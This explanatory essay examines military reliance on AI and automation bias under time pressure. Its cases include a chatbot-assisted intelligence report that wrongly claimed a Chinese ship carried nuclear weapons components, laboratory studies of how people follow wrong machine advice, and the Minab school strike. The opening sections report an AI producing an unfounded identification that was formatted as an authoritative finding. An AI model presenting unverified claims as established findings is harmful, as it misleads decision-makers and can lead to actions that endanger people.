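The analyst had reason to be sceptical even without knowing how chatbots work. Cargoes of nuclear weapons components are extremely rare, and the arithmetic of false alarms applies to documents as well as images. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries such components, and a tool wrongly reports them on one harmless ship in 1,000. In 10,000 ships, it will raise about ten false alarms and at most one correct one. Earlier suspicion of this ship would make the alarm more likely to be correct, but none appears in the public accounts.

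The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. Only one person sees a strange answer in a chat window, but the report's readers got the claim without the conversation that produced it. Officials learned only on closer inspection that AI had helped produce the report, which suggests that it had no prominent label like the border the NGA puts around its automated products.

A closer look at the source stopped the boarding. Supporters of faster processing can reasonably say that a human check worked before anyone acted. That check would probably catch the next such error too if officials review the source before every boarding, but it was luck if somebody just happened to have doubts. CNN's sources don't appear to have settled which it was. The officials also had time to check because a boarding takes time to prepare, and a strike within minutes would not have given them that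 chance.

The United States made a similar error without AI in 1993, when it accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of confrontation, a search in a Saudi port found none. That false claim went further than the one in 2026, because inspectors boarded the ship. AI's distinctive contribution in 2026 seems to have been to let a single analyst turn a cargo list into a finished report with little effort and, apparently, little help from anyone who might have objected.

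### Pressure to produce faster

One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community since these tools became common. The Indian Express reports that, according to some intelligence officials, the rapid spread of AI has put analysts under pressure to work faster. In Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, and one said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

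These are impressions from people who chose to talk to a reporter. Nobody has published a count of such errors or compared young analysts with older ones. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, are a better test of the claim about trust. The claim about pressure fits the January AI strategy's emphasis on speed.

Military use of AI has grown. The Pentagon says that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI platform, in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Hegseth said at its launch that it would let staff do research, analyse images and "format documents", according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. There is no evidence that the analyst in the ship episode used the platform. But if even one prompt in a million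 had led to a serious false report, there would have been dozens of such reports in those five months.

Different parts of the government use different tools under different safety rules, and officials told CNN that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. A source familiar with military policy said that AI is increasingly used in targeting and that there is "no real guidance" on how human involvement will prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

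Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon responded to CNN's requests for comment. Central Command did not immediately respond either, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. The account therefore relies on the four sources and has been neither officially confirmed nor denied.

### Why a standard format lends authority

An intelligence report has a fixed layout so that a busy reader can find the subject, the source and the judgment quickly. Readers also learned from experience that a report with this layout had usually come from a trained analyst who had read the sources, and that a reviewer had often checked it. The layout took skill and time to produce, so for years it was fair evidence that someone had done this work.

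A language model can produce the familiar layout of an intelligence report in seconds from any input. Readers can then infer much less from the format about the work behind it, but those who have trusted it for years have no reason to change their habits until something goes wrong. Secrecy makes them rely more on appearances, because many aren't cleared to see the intercept or speak to the informant. The Maritime Executive describes the ship report as "formatted like any other", and Schuler writes that its familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product.

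### What Directive 203 requires

The United States already has rules meant to stop an unsupported claim from passing as a finding. The intelligence agencies adopted common analytic standards after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, as The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* recounts. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out nine of them. Four bear directly on the ship report. Analysts must:

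- describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods
- express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments
- distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments
- consider alternative explanations

The directive also gives words of probability a fixed meaning, so that "likely" doesn't mean 55 per cent to the writer and 90 per cent to the reader.

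| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence differs from probability because it reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, someone who has tested a fair coin can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent.

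A report on the ship that met these standards might have said that the manifest listed an item with both civilian and nuclear uses, and that a nuclear use was unlikely. In a separate sentence, it would have said that confidence was low because the identification came from a chatbot and nobody had checked it against the manifest. Commanders might still have wanted to watch the ship, since even a small chance of nuclear cargo is serious, but they would have had much less reason to send a boarding team. The public accounts don't say whether the report had to meet the directive or whether anyone reviewed it against the standards.

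The standards are also easy to imitate. A model can write "we assess with moderate confidence" when no one has weighed the evidence, and the sentence will look the same as one an experienced analyst spent a day on. The Cipher Brief's essay supports the standards but warns that they can become a "performative" exercise even when people apply them.

More precise numbers don't solve this. The essay that Head Topics summarises describes a night in May 2011 when President Obama's advisers, using much the same evidence, gave him different estimates of whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. In the essay's hypothetical, an AI system reduces their views to a 63.7 per cent probability. That figure would count as "likely" on the directive's scale, but the president would not have seen that his advisers disagreed, or why.

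Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, has said the agency's analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. According to The Cipher Brief, they still have to work out questions such as how much confidence a machine-generated finding deserves and how a reader can tell an AI's synthesis from a person's judgment.

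## How people review machine output under time pressure

The case of the Chinese ship shows that reviewers can catch a machine's errors, but not how often they do. Researchers have measured this by giving people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Some have also varied the time allowed. People in a hurry usually rely more on the machine, whether it is right or wrong. Time pressure can therefore make the machine's help more valuable on average while letting more of its mistakes through.

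### Two ways to fail

Automation bias includes two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong flag, as when an analyst accepts the label "missile launcher" on a well-driller's truck. A reviewer makes an error of omission by overlooking something because the machine did not flag it, such as a real launcher under a net or a family in the next yard. Researchers call the opposite failure, rejecting good advice from the machine, algorithm aversion.

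The formula for errors that get through leaves out errors of omission, because a launcher that the software missed never reaches the reviewer's queue.

Most experiments test only errors of commission, but *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* gives some idea of how time pressure affects searching. People looked for a target in X-ray images of bags, some with less time than others. Accuracy fell from 90.4 per cent to 83.7 per cent under high time pressure. It fell by 9.4 percentage points for bags that contained a target and 4.0 for bags that didn't, so time pressure mainly made people miss targets. Accuracy was also slightly lower with an automated aid (86.3 per cent) than without one (88.3 per cent). The time-pressure figures combine results with and without the aid, so they don't show how many of the extra misses were due to it.

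### Aircraft identification with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment with a military theme. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. Participants learned which features to look for, practised five times with feedback, then had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

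How often people switched their answers after AI advice depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate both their own understanding and the technology.

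The differences are modest, and switching was the right choice whenever the advice was correct. Participants also did poorly at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. After AI advice, those who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every one wrong.

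In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main test used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of decisions, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

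Both figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they include people whose first answer was wrong and who therefore had no correct answer to abandon. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent. If each group's first answers in the main test were right as often as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11 per cent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 per cent of the public's.

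Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when it was still in testing. The young members of the public barely distinguished the two cases. The cadets' habit is useful only if reviewers have honest information about testing, which the Pentagon may not always be able to give them for a new model.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 the course director invited. In both studies, a round's difficulty depended on both the deadline and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so neither study isolates the effect of haste.

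### The effect of a deadline

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 online volunteers 20 minutes of logic puzzles about prescribing medicines to sick aliens. Some participants saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, which they could overrun. Others saw no clock. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. The table shows three of the groups. "Bad advice" means a wrong or second-best recommendation.

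| | Accuracy, no clock | Accuracy, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Bad advice followed, no clock | Bad advice followed, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI advice shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| AI advice shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Supporters of faster processing can point to the accuracy columns, where time pressure lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points for unaided people but by only about three for people with AI advice. Critics can point to the last two columns, where the share of bad recommendations that people followed rose by almost half under time pressure when the advice appeared with the puzzle.

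By the formula for errors that get through, the higher pace adds to the problem. At 76 seconds per puzzle, someone who sees the advice first solves about 47 puzzles an hour, receives bad advice on 19 and follows it on about 8. At 41 seconds, the same person solves about 88, receives bad advice on 35 and follows it on about 21. The person solves 85 per cent more puzzles but follows more than two and a half times as many bad recommendations.

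In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. Once participants had worked with the clock, they kept working fast without it. If analysts behave the same way, a quiet shift after a busy one may not be enough to restore careful checking.

Machine output can mislead experts too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff, most of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold used in genetic testing.

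Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, about 7 per cent each. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. The countdown did not make the experts give way to wrong advice more often, but it may have made their mistakes larger. The evidence for larger mistakes is weak because there were only 19 cases in each group. Each set of 280 includes assessments where the AI was right, so the 7 per cent figure understates how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment.

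The AI reduced the pathologists' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But at the 25 per cent threshold, where the decision changes, wrong advice led them to abandon 38 correct judgments, while right advice led them to correct only 29 wrong ones. A targeting tool could likewise improve estimates on average yet cause more wrong decisions than it prevents, if its errors cluster around the line between attacking and holding fire.

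Other experiments had mixed results:

- In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, software helped people compare faces at every speed, and most of all under the tightest deadline. Hurried participants followed the software more but did not accept significantly more of its errors. It made few errors, so the test could easily have missed an increase.
- Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen an X-ray image of luggage. The aid offset the harm from haste only if its advice came after the person's own assessment.
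- In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, people matched missiles to missions in a simulated strike plan. They called on the automation more under time pressure, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly.

Whether relying on a machine helps depends on how reliable it is. In a simulated search for targets from a drone, operators under time pressure relied more on an automated aid. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when it wasn't.

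### Checking a language model's answers

Reviewers of written reports face a different task, because they have to compare a statement with its source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public, who had no deadline, to check an AI's answers to questions about three science news articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

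The groups' overall accuracy was similar, at 86, 83 and 81 per cent, and chance could explain the gaps. But the group with the explanations accepted far more answers. The averages make it possible to work out roughly how many errors each group caught. Let *a* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *b* the share of wrong ones:

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*

accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*)

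Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives *b* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. The share of errors caught is 1 − *b*.

| What the reviewer saw | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Language model's explanation | 25 | 86.5% | about 40% |

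The explanations led people to accept almost all the right answers, so the overall score hid their failure to catch wrong ones. If 2 per cent of the answers had been wrong instead of 30 per cent, this group might have had the best overall accuracy of the three while still missing most of the errors.

The researchers told the model that wrote the explanations to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was incorrect. A model told to look for faults might have helped more. Participants who saw the explanations also couldn't open the article. Analysts may be in a similar position when they receive a finished report without the intercepts behind it.

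Deadlines appear to discourage people from using the evidence they have. The participants in *PaperTrail* (2026) used a language-model research tool that linked claims to evidence. More than half said time constraints made it harder to use the tool properly, and one said the short deadline led to more reliance on the AI and less checking. These are participants' impressions, not measurements of how many errors they caught.

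In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who had a language model from the start wrote better essays when they had too little time. When they had enough time, they tended to do worse than people who had first worked alone. People who had the model from the start also remembered less of the information provided than people who had no model at all. An analyst who doesn't remember what was in an intercept is less likely to notice an error in a summary of it.

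### Why reviewers stop looking

A hurried reviewer has less attention to give each item. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which stress from time pressure narrowed people's perception, reduced their vigilance and limited the information they could hold in mind. A reviewer in that state may check a truck that the software has marked with a yellow box but not the farm equipment beside it.

The order of information matters as well. People tend to start from the first answer they see, the anchor, and adjust away from it with effort. If time runs out early, they end up closer to the anchor. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as a weighted average:

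final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × machine's estimate

Here *w* is the weight a person gives the machine. The pathologists' average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. At those weights, someone whose own estimate was 20 per cent and who then saw an AI estimate of 60 per cent would settle on about 39 per cent without the countdown and 42 per cent with it. Giving advice about half the weight can be sensible if the adviser is good and independent, but the pathologists also moved towards the AI when it was wrong, though less strongly.

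Anchoring could explain why it often helps to have people answer before they see the AI's advice, since their own judgment then becomes the anchor. Swaroop and colleagues mention experiments by Cao and others in which people with less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually relied on it less. In Maven, however, the label is already on the screen when the analyst starts reviewing.

People can also learn to stop checking a machine that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If one item in 1,000 is wrong and each check takes two minutes, a reviewer needs more than 33 hours, on average, to find one mistake, and so gets little reward for checking carefully.

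A force can still be better off with a more accurate model, even if people check it less. If careful reviewers let through ten of a weak model's 50 mistakes, a better model that makes only five is safer even if nobody checks it. The danger comes when conditions change. If the better model moves from desert to snow and starts making 50 mistakes, reviewers who have lost the habit of checking could let nearly all of them through.

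Shared responsibility can weaken checking in a similar way. Suppose an officer working alone misses 20 per cent of errors, but when two officers review the same items, each misses half because they rely on the other. Even if their mistakes are independent, together they miss 25 per cent, more than the one officer working alone. People may also feel less responsible when the machine does more of the work.

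Finally, rejecting an item usually takes more effort than accepting it. Accepting may take one click, while rejecting can mean finding evidence, writing a reason and holding up colleagues. Irons and colleagues found that the explanations raised acceptance most when answers were lists or summaries, which were harder to check. They suggest people may have been avoiding effort. Checking was even harder for the artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept", because he had little idea why the software had flagged each target.

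### From volunteers to trained staff

Most of these experiments used members of the public who had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that looked for automation bias in people using AI advice. Many of the studies that found this bias used paid online workers, who have an incentive to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker in studies where specialists did tasks that matched their own work, and these included all four studies that found no automation bias.

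This is a good reason not to apply the 59 per cent from the alien puzzles to military analysts. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. But the pathologists still abandoned some correct answers, even though they were specialists doing a familiar task. The cadets were students, and they faced no enemy, fatigue or commander waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests with serving officers and enlisted leaders.

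In one respect, reviewers may do better in the laboratory than they would at work. The AI was wrong or second-best in 40 per cent of the puzzles, and about 30 per cent of the answers about the news articles were wrong, so participants saw mistakes often enough to stay suspicious. An analyst who sees one mistake a week gets much less practice. But analysts may be able to order another picture or call a colleague, which the volunteers couldn't do.

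The experiments support a fairly confident claim that deadlines tend to increase people's reliance on advice they have already seen. They don't show how often reviewers catch Maven's errors. None tested analysts reviewing real target files, where a careful check might take several minutes or several hours.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also make results worse by overruling the system. In Rieger and Manzey's experiments, the person and the automation together mostly did worse than the automation alone. The same happened in the face-matching task at every level of time pressure. The pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first judgment, whether or not the AI was right.

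Human review can still improve on the AI alone. When Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how often they followed bad advice, the half who followed it less did better than both the AI alone and people without AI. The other half did not consistently beat the AI. Average accuracy also treats letting a launcher escape and killing a well-driller as equal mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public showed "algorithm aversion" in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it appears to count everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, including people who had been right from the start. The public's total of 1,592 trials is close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560), including those in which the AI agreed with the participant.

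People under time pressure can reject correct machine output. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. The US Navy's investigation supports the slightly narrower claim that data recorded by Aegis showed the plane climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, while some of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The crew had only a few minutes to decide, and haste strengthened their belief that they were under attack rather than their trust in the machine.

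### The Patriot incidents of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Patriot's software tracks objects in the air and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. It misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

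A separate safeguard, known as identification friend or foe, should have identified the Tornado as friendly. Aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal, but the battery received no valid reply. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary attributed the accident to several factors, including overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, a probable fault in the Tornado's equipment and the battery's lack of full communications. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The investigators concluded that a short delay would probably have let the software reclassify the jet as its path changed.

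In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, similarly found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews learned to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which people might be too slow. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged, even a very low false-alarm rate could be deadly. The board called for more operator involvement and control.

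Horowitz and Kahn describe the incidents as a complicated chain of human and machine failures, to which the organisation contributed by defaulting to automated settings. This differs from one reviewer being careless, because the crews were doing much of what the Army had trained them to do. An experiment on individual volunteers can't measure the effect of such training.

### The dispute over Lavender

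In the war in Gaza, reviews were reportedly even shorter than the Patriot crew's minute. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark Palestinians as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said the military knew from an earlier check of a sample that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong.

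An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name could approve 180 in an hour. If 10 per cent were wrong, the officer would have 18 mistakes to catch. Checking for a man's voice might reveal that the system had marked a woman, but it wouldn't reveal that the system had marked a man who had taken over a militant's old phone. The volunteers who checked answers about a news article took longer than 20 seconds, even when they had a language model's explanation.

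The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and further restrictions in military directives.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to review each name were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they attribute how the military used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, automation bias may have had little effect on how the system was used. A commander who knowingly accepts a 10 per cent error rate has made a policy decision, and more attentive reviewers would not change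 it unless they had the authority and time to reject names.

The officers' account and the military's can both be partly true, since a written rule may require an independent examination that a busy unit cuts to a few seconds. To find out how often that happened, outsiders would need records of which files officers opened, how long they spent on each and how many names they rejected.

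## What went wrong before the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city of 80,000 people in southern Iran. US target data listed the site as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful armed force. The school had had its own walls and entrance for about nine years.

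The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report. Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, mainly at CNN and Bloomberg. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, draws on officials directly involved in the investigation and more than two dozen other people, all unnamed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the news organisations used the same sources, so their agreement on a point is weaker confirmation than it may look. The satellite pictures of the site are much firmer evidence because anyone can buy and examine them.

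### The strike and the death toll

A UN fact-finding mission put the strike between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m., during the school week. It counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026), from the advocacy outlet YAC News. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

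Accounts of the death toll range from just over 150 to more than 180. The highest figure is an early one from Iranian state media, which Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore relayed in March in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) and ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) each give another high figure. Shalev's newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) includes the count by Minab's prosecutor and a separate independent count. The news site SAN gives Amnesty International's figure.

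| Dead | Children among them | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 182 | 168 | Iranian state media, in Cohen and colleagues |
| At least 175 | "Many" | Kumar |
| More than 165 | No figure | ABC News |
| 157 | 123 | Independent investigators, in Shalev |
| 156 | 120 | Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev; Amnesty International, in SAN |
| More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |

The detailed counts are close to 156, though some may rely on the same Iranian records. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) divides the total into 120 pupils, 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Of the pupils, 73 were boys and 47 were girls, although President Trump and some news reports have called the site a girls' school.

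### How the record fell behind the site

In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base are parts of one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, according to Cohen and colleagues. The Los Angeles Times reports that the walls and entrances were completed in about 2017 and describes a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

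In 2019 at least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and logged remarks about them, Bloomberg reported in June 2026. But the analyst's system was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The wording of the note is not public. It matters because a later reader would have learned far more from, say, "This building is now a school" than from "new wall inside the compound".

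The target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. According to SAN's summary of a CNN report, the old intelligence came from two databases, the Modernized Integrated Database and MARS, a newer AI-powered system that the Pentagon designed to replace it. Both store records about sites, and neither is part of Maven. The Pentagon's systems carried warnings that some of the Iranian records were out of date and needed review.

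The warnings are central to the case because they mean the Pentagon already had information about the weakness of its own data. Cohen's July report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, includes the school among the strikes that commanders approved despite such warnings. Nobody has published the warning on the Minab record, the date of the record's last review, or the number of other records that carried warnings.

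### The last days before the war

In the final days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it came out among those recommended for the first day.

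In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The work includes assessing how each target fits the operation's objectives, which is part of validation, not vetting. If Maven mainly sped up this assessment, the time saved came from a step where staff were unlikely to find the mistake anyway, because an IRGC naval facility did fit the objectives.

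Central Command then created coordinates for the strike using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to two people who told Cohen and colleagues about the investigation's preliminary findings.

Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes in Iran despite the warnings in the databases. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. No commander has given a public account of the decision.

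Civilian harm mitigation staff did not see the Minab site. Their job is to map civilian presence around a target and propose less harmful options. The Biden administration built up these teams after the Kabul strike of 2021, and at one point about 200 people across the Pentagon did this work. Hegseth cut them by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. SAN, citing a ProPublica investigation, reports that the command later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. It is unclear from public accounts whether anyone had returned before 28 February.

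The cuts were only part of the reason. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon had decided not to involve the group in planning and operations. No rule required a civilian harm review, although such reviews had become routine in recent years.

### Haste

One explanation for the strike is that the order for a massive first day left too little time to check the targets. Officials involved in the investigation said that the order shortened the time for finalising the target list, and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The commanders' reported "expediency" fits this explanation. With a few more days, staff could have worked through the records that carried warnings and looked at recent images. Anyone who compared the December 2025 image with the one from 2013 would have seen a wall, a second entrance and a playground.

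Speed brought little benefit because the target was a building. A mobile missile launcher will probably have moved if a force takes two hours to act, as the earlier example showed, but the naval base in Minab could not move. The opening attack did depend on surprise, and planners had reason to want many sites hit before Iran could react. The need for surprise limits the time available for launching missiles, but staff can still check the records of fixed sites weeks or years beforehand.

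Commanders could also have struck the rest of the base without hitting the school. The two hits on the school were part of a larger attack on the compound, and the building was one of more than a thousand targets on the first day.

The Pentagon has not released the number of records that had warnings, so it is unclear how much heeding them all would have limited the attack. If 30 of the 1,000 records had warnings, commanders could have dropped or rechecked those sites and still carried out almost the whole attack. If 600 had them, commanders could hardly have met an order to strike 1,000 targets within a day without using records that needed review. In that case, much of the responsibility would lie with whoever set the size and date of the attack, and less with the officers who approved individual targets.

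Haste can't explain why the record was wrong in the first place. The fence went up about ten years before the war, and the database did not change even though nobody was rushing to prepare a strike on Minab for most of that time. Extra days in February would have helped only if staff had used them to check how old the records were, and they might have used them to work on flight paths and the choice of weapons instead.

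### Old data and too few people

A second explanation is that the database and the people responsible for it were to blame. Supporters of this view can point out that the mistake existed before anyone put the site into Maven. A headquarters with paper files and no AI would have selected the same building from the same record. RUSI takes this view, and a US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

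The earlier model of ageing records gives a rough estimate of how likely such errors are. If buildings change use every ten years on average, a record of a site from 2013 has roughly a 70 per cent chance of being out of date by early 2026. The ten-year average is invented, and military buildings may change use less often. Whatever the true figure, a new picture of the site would reduce the risk of relying on an outdated record, while faster processing in the final week would not.

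The best historical parallel is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. A bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the embassy and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, about 300 metres away. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, told Congress that July that a CIA officer had the target's street address but no coordinates. The officer estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, and mistakenly arrived at the embassy's location.

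Later checks should have caught this, since an embassy is a protected site. But China had moved its embassy to the new building in 1996, and none of the military and intelligence databases that reviewers used had the new location, so a search for protected sites near the coordinates found no problem. One intelligence officer suspected that the target was in the wrong place and told colleagues before the attack, but could not stop it. China rejected the American account of an accident.

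The Belgrade planners chose the right organisation but placed it in the wrong building, while those in Minab had the right building, but its function had changed. The cases are otherwise very similar. In both, reviewers relied on databases that described the place as it used to be, and someone had noticed something that did not reach the people making the decision. No AI was involved in Belgrade, so this kind of error can happen without it, though that doesn't rule out software having contributed in Minab. The Belgrade planners were also under time pressure, because NATO was more than six weeks into its campaign and its commanders wanted more targets.

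The cuts to civilian harm staff strengthen the case against the Pentagon's own choices. Most reviewers start with a target's file, but civilian harm staff start with the people who live, work and study around the target, so they have a reason to look at a map of the town's schools and clinics. The school in Minab operated openly. A reviewer who found it on a local map would have had a source of information independent of the target database, and a reason to ask which building was the school.

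It is less certain that a full team would have reached the Minab site in time. Suppose, using invented working hours, that each member had three 12-hour days before the war and the team had 1,000 targets to review. Ten people would have had about 22 minutes for each target, and one person about two. If they had concentrated on 200 sites in populated areas, ten people would have had 108 minutes for each and one person 11. This suggests that ten people, but not one, could have usefully reviewed the most dangerous sites. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it was unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about Minab. A larger team would also not have helped if commanders still left it out of the planning.

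According to CNN's sources, senior commanders went ahead despite warnings, knowing that some of the data was bad. If so, better upkeep of the data would not fully solve the problem. The school was on the target list because of old records, and it seems to have stayed there because of the hurry in late February.

### What staff expected of Maven

The third explanation, from officials involved in the investigation, is that some personnel at Central Command relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear where this expectation came from. If they did hold it, seeing no flag on the Minab record would have given them unjustified confidence in the record, which is a form of automation bias.

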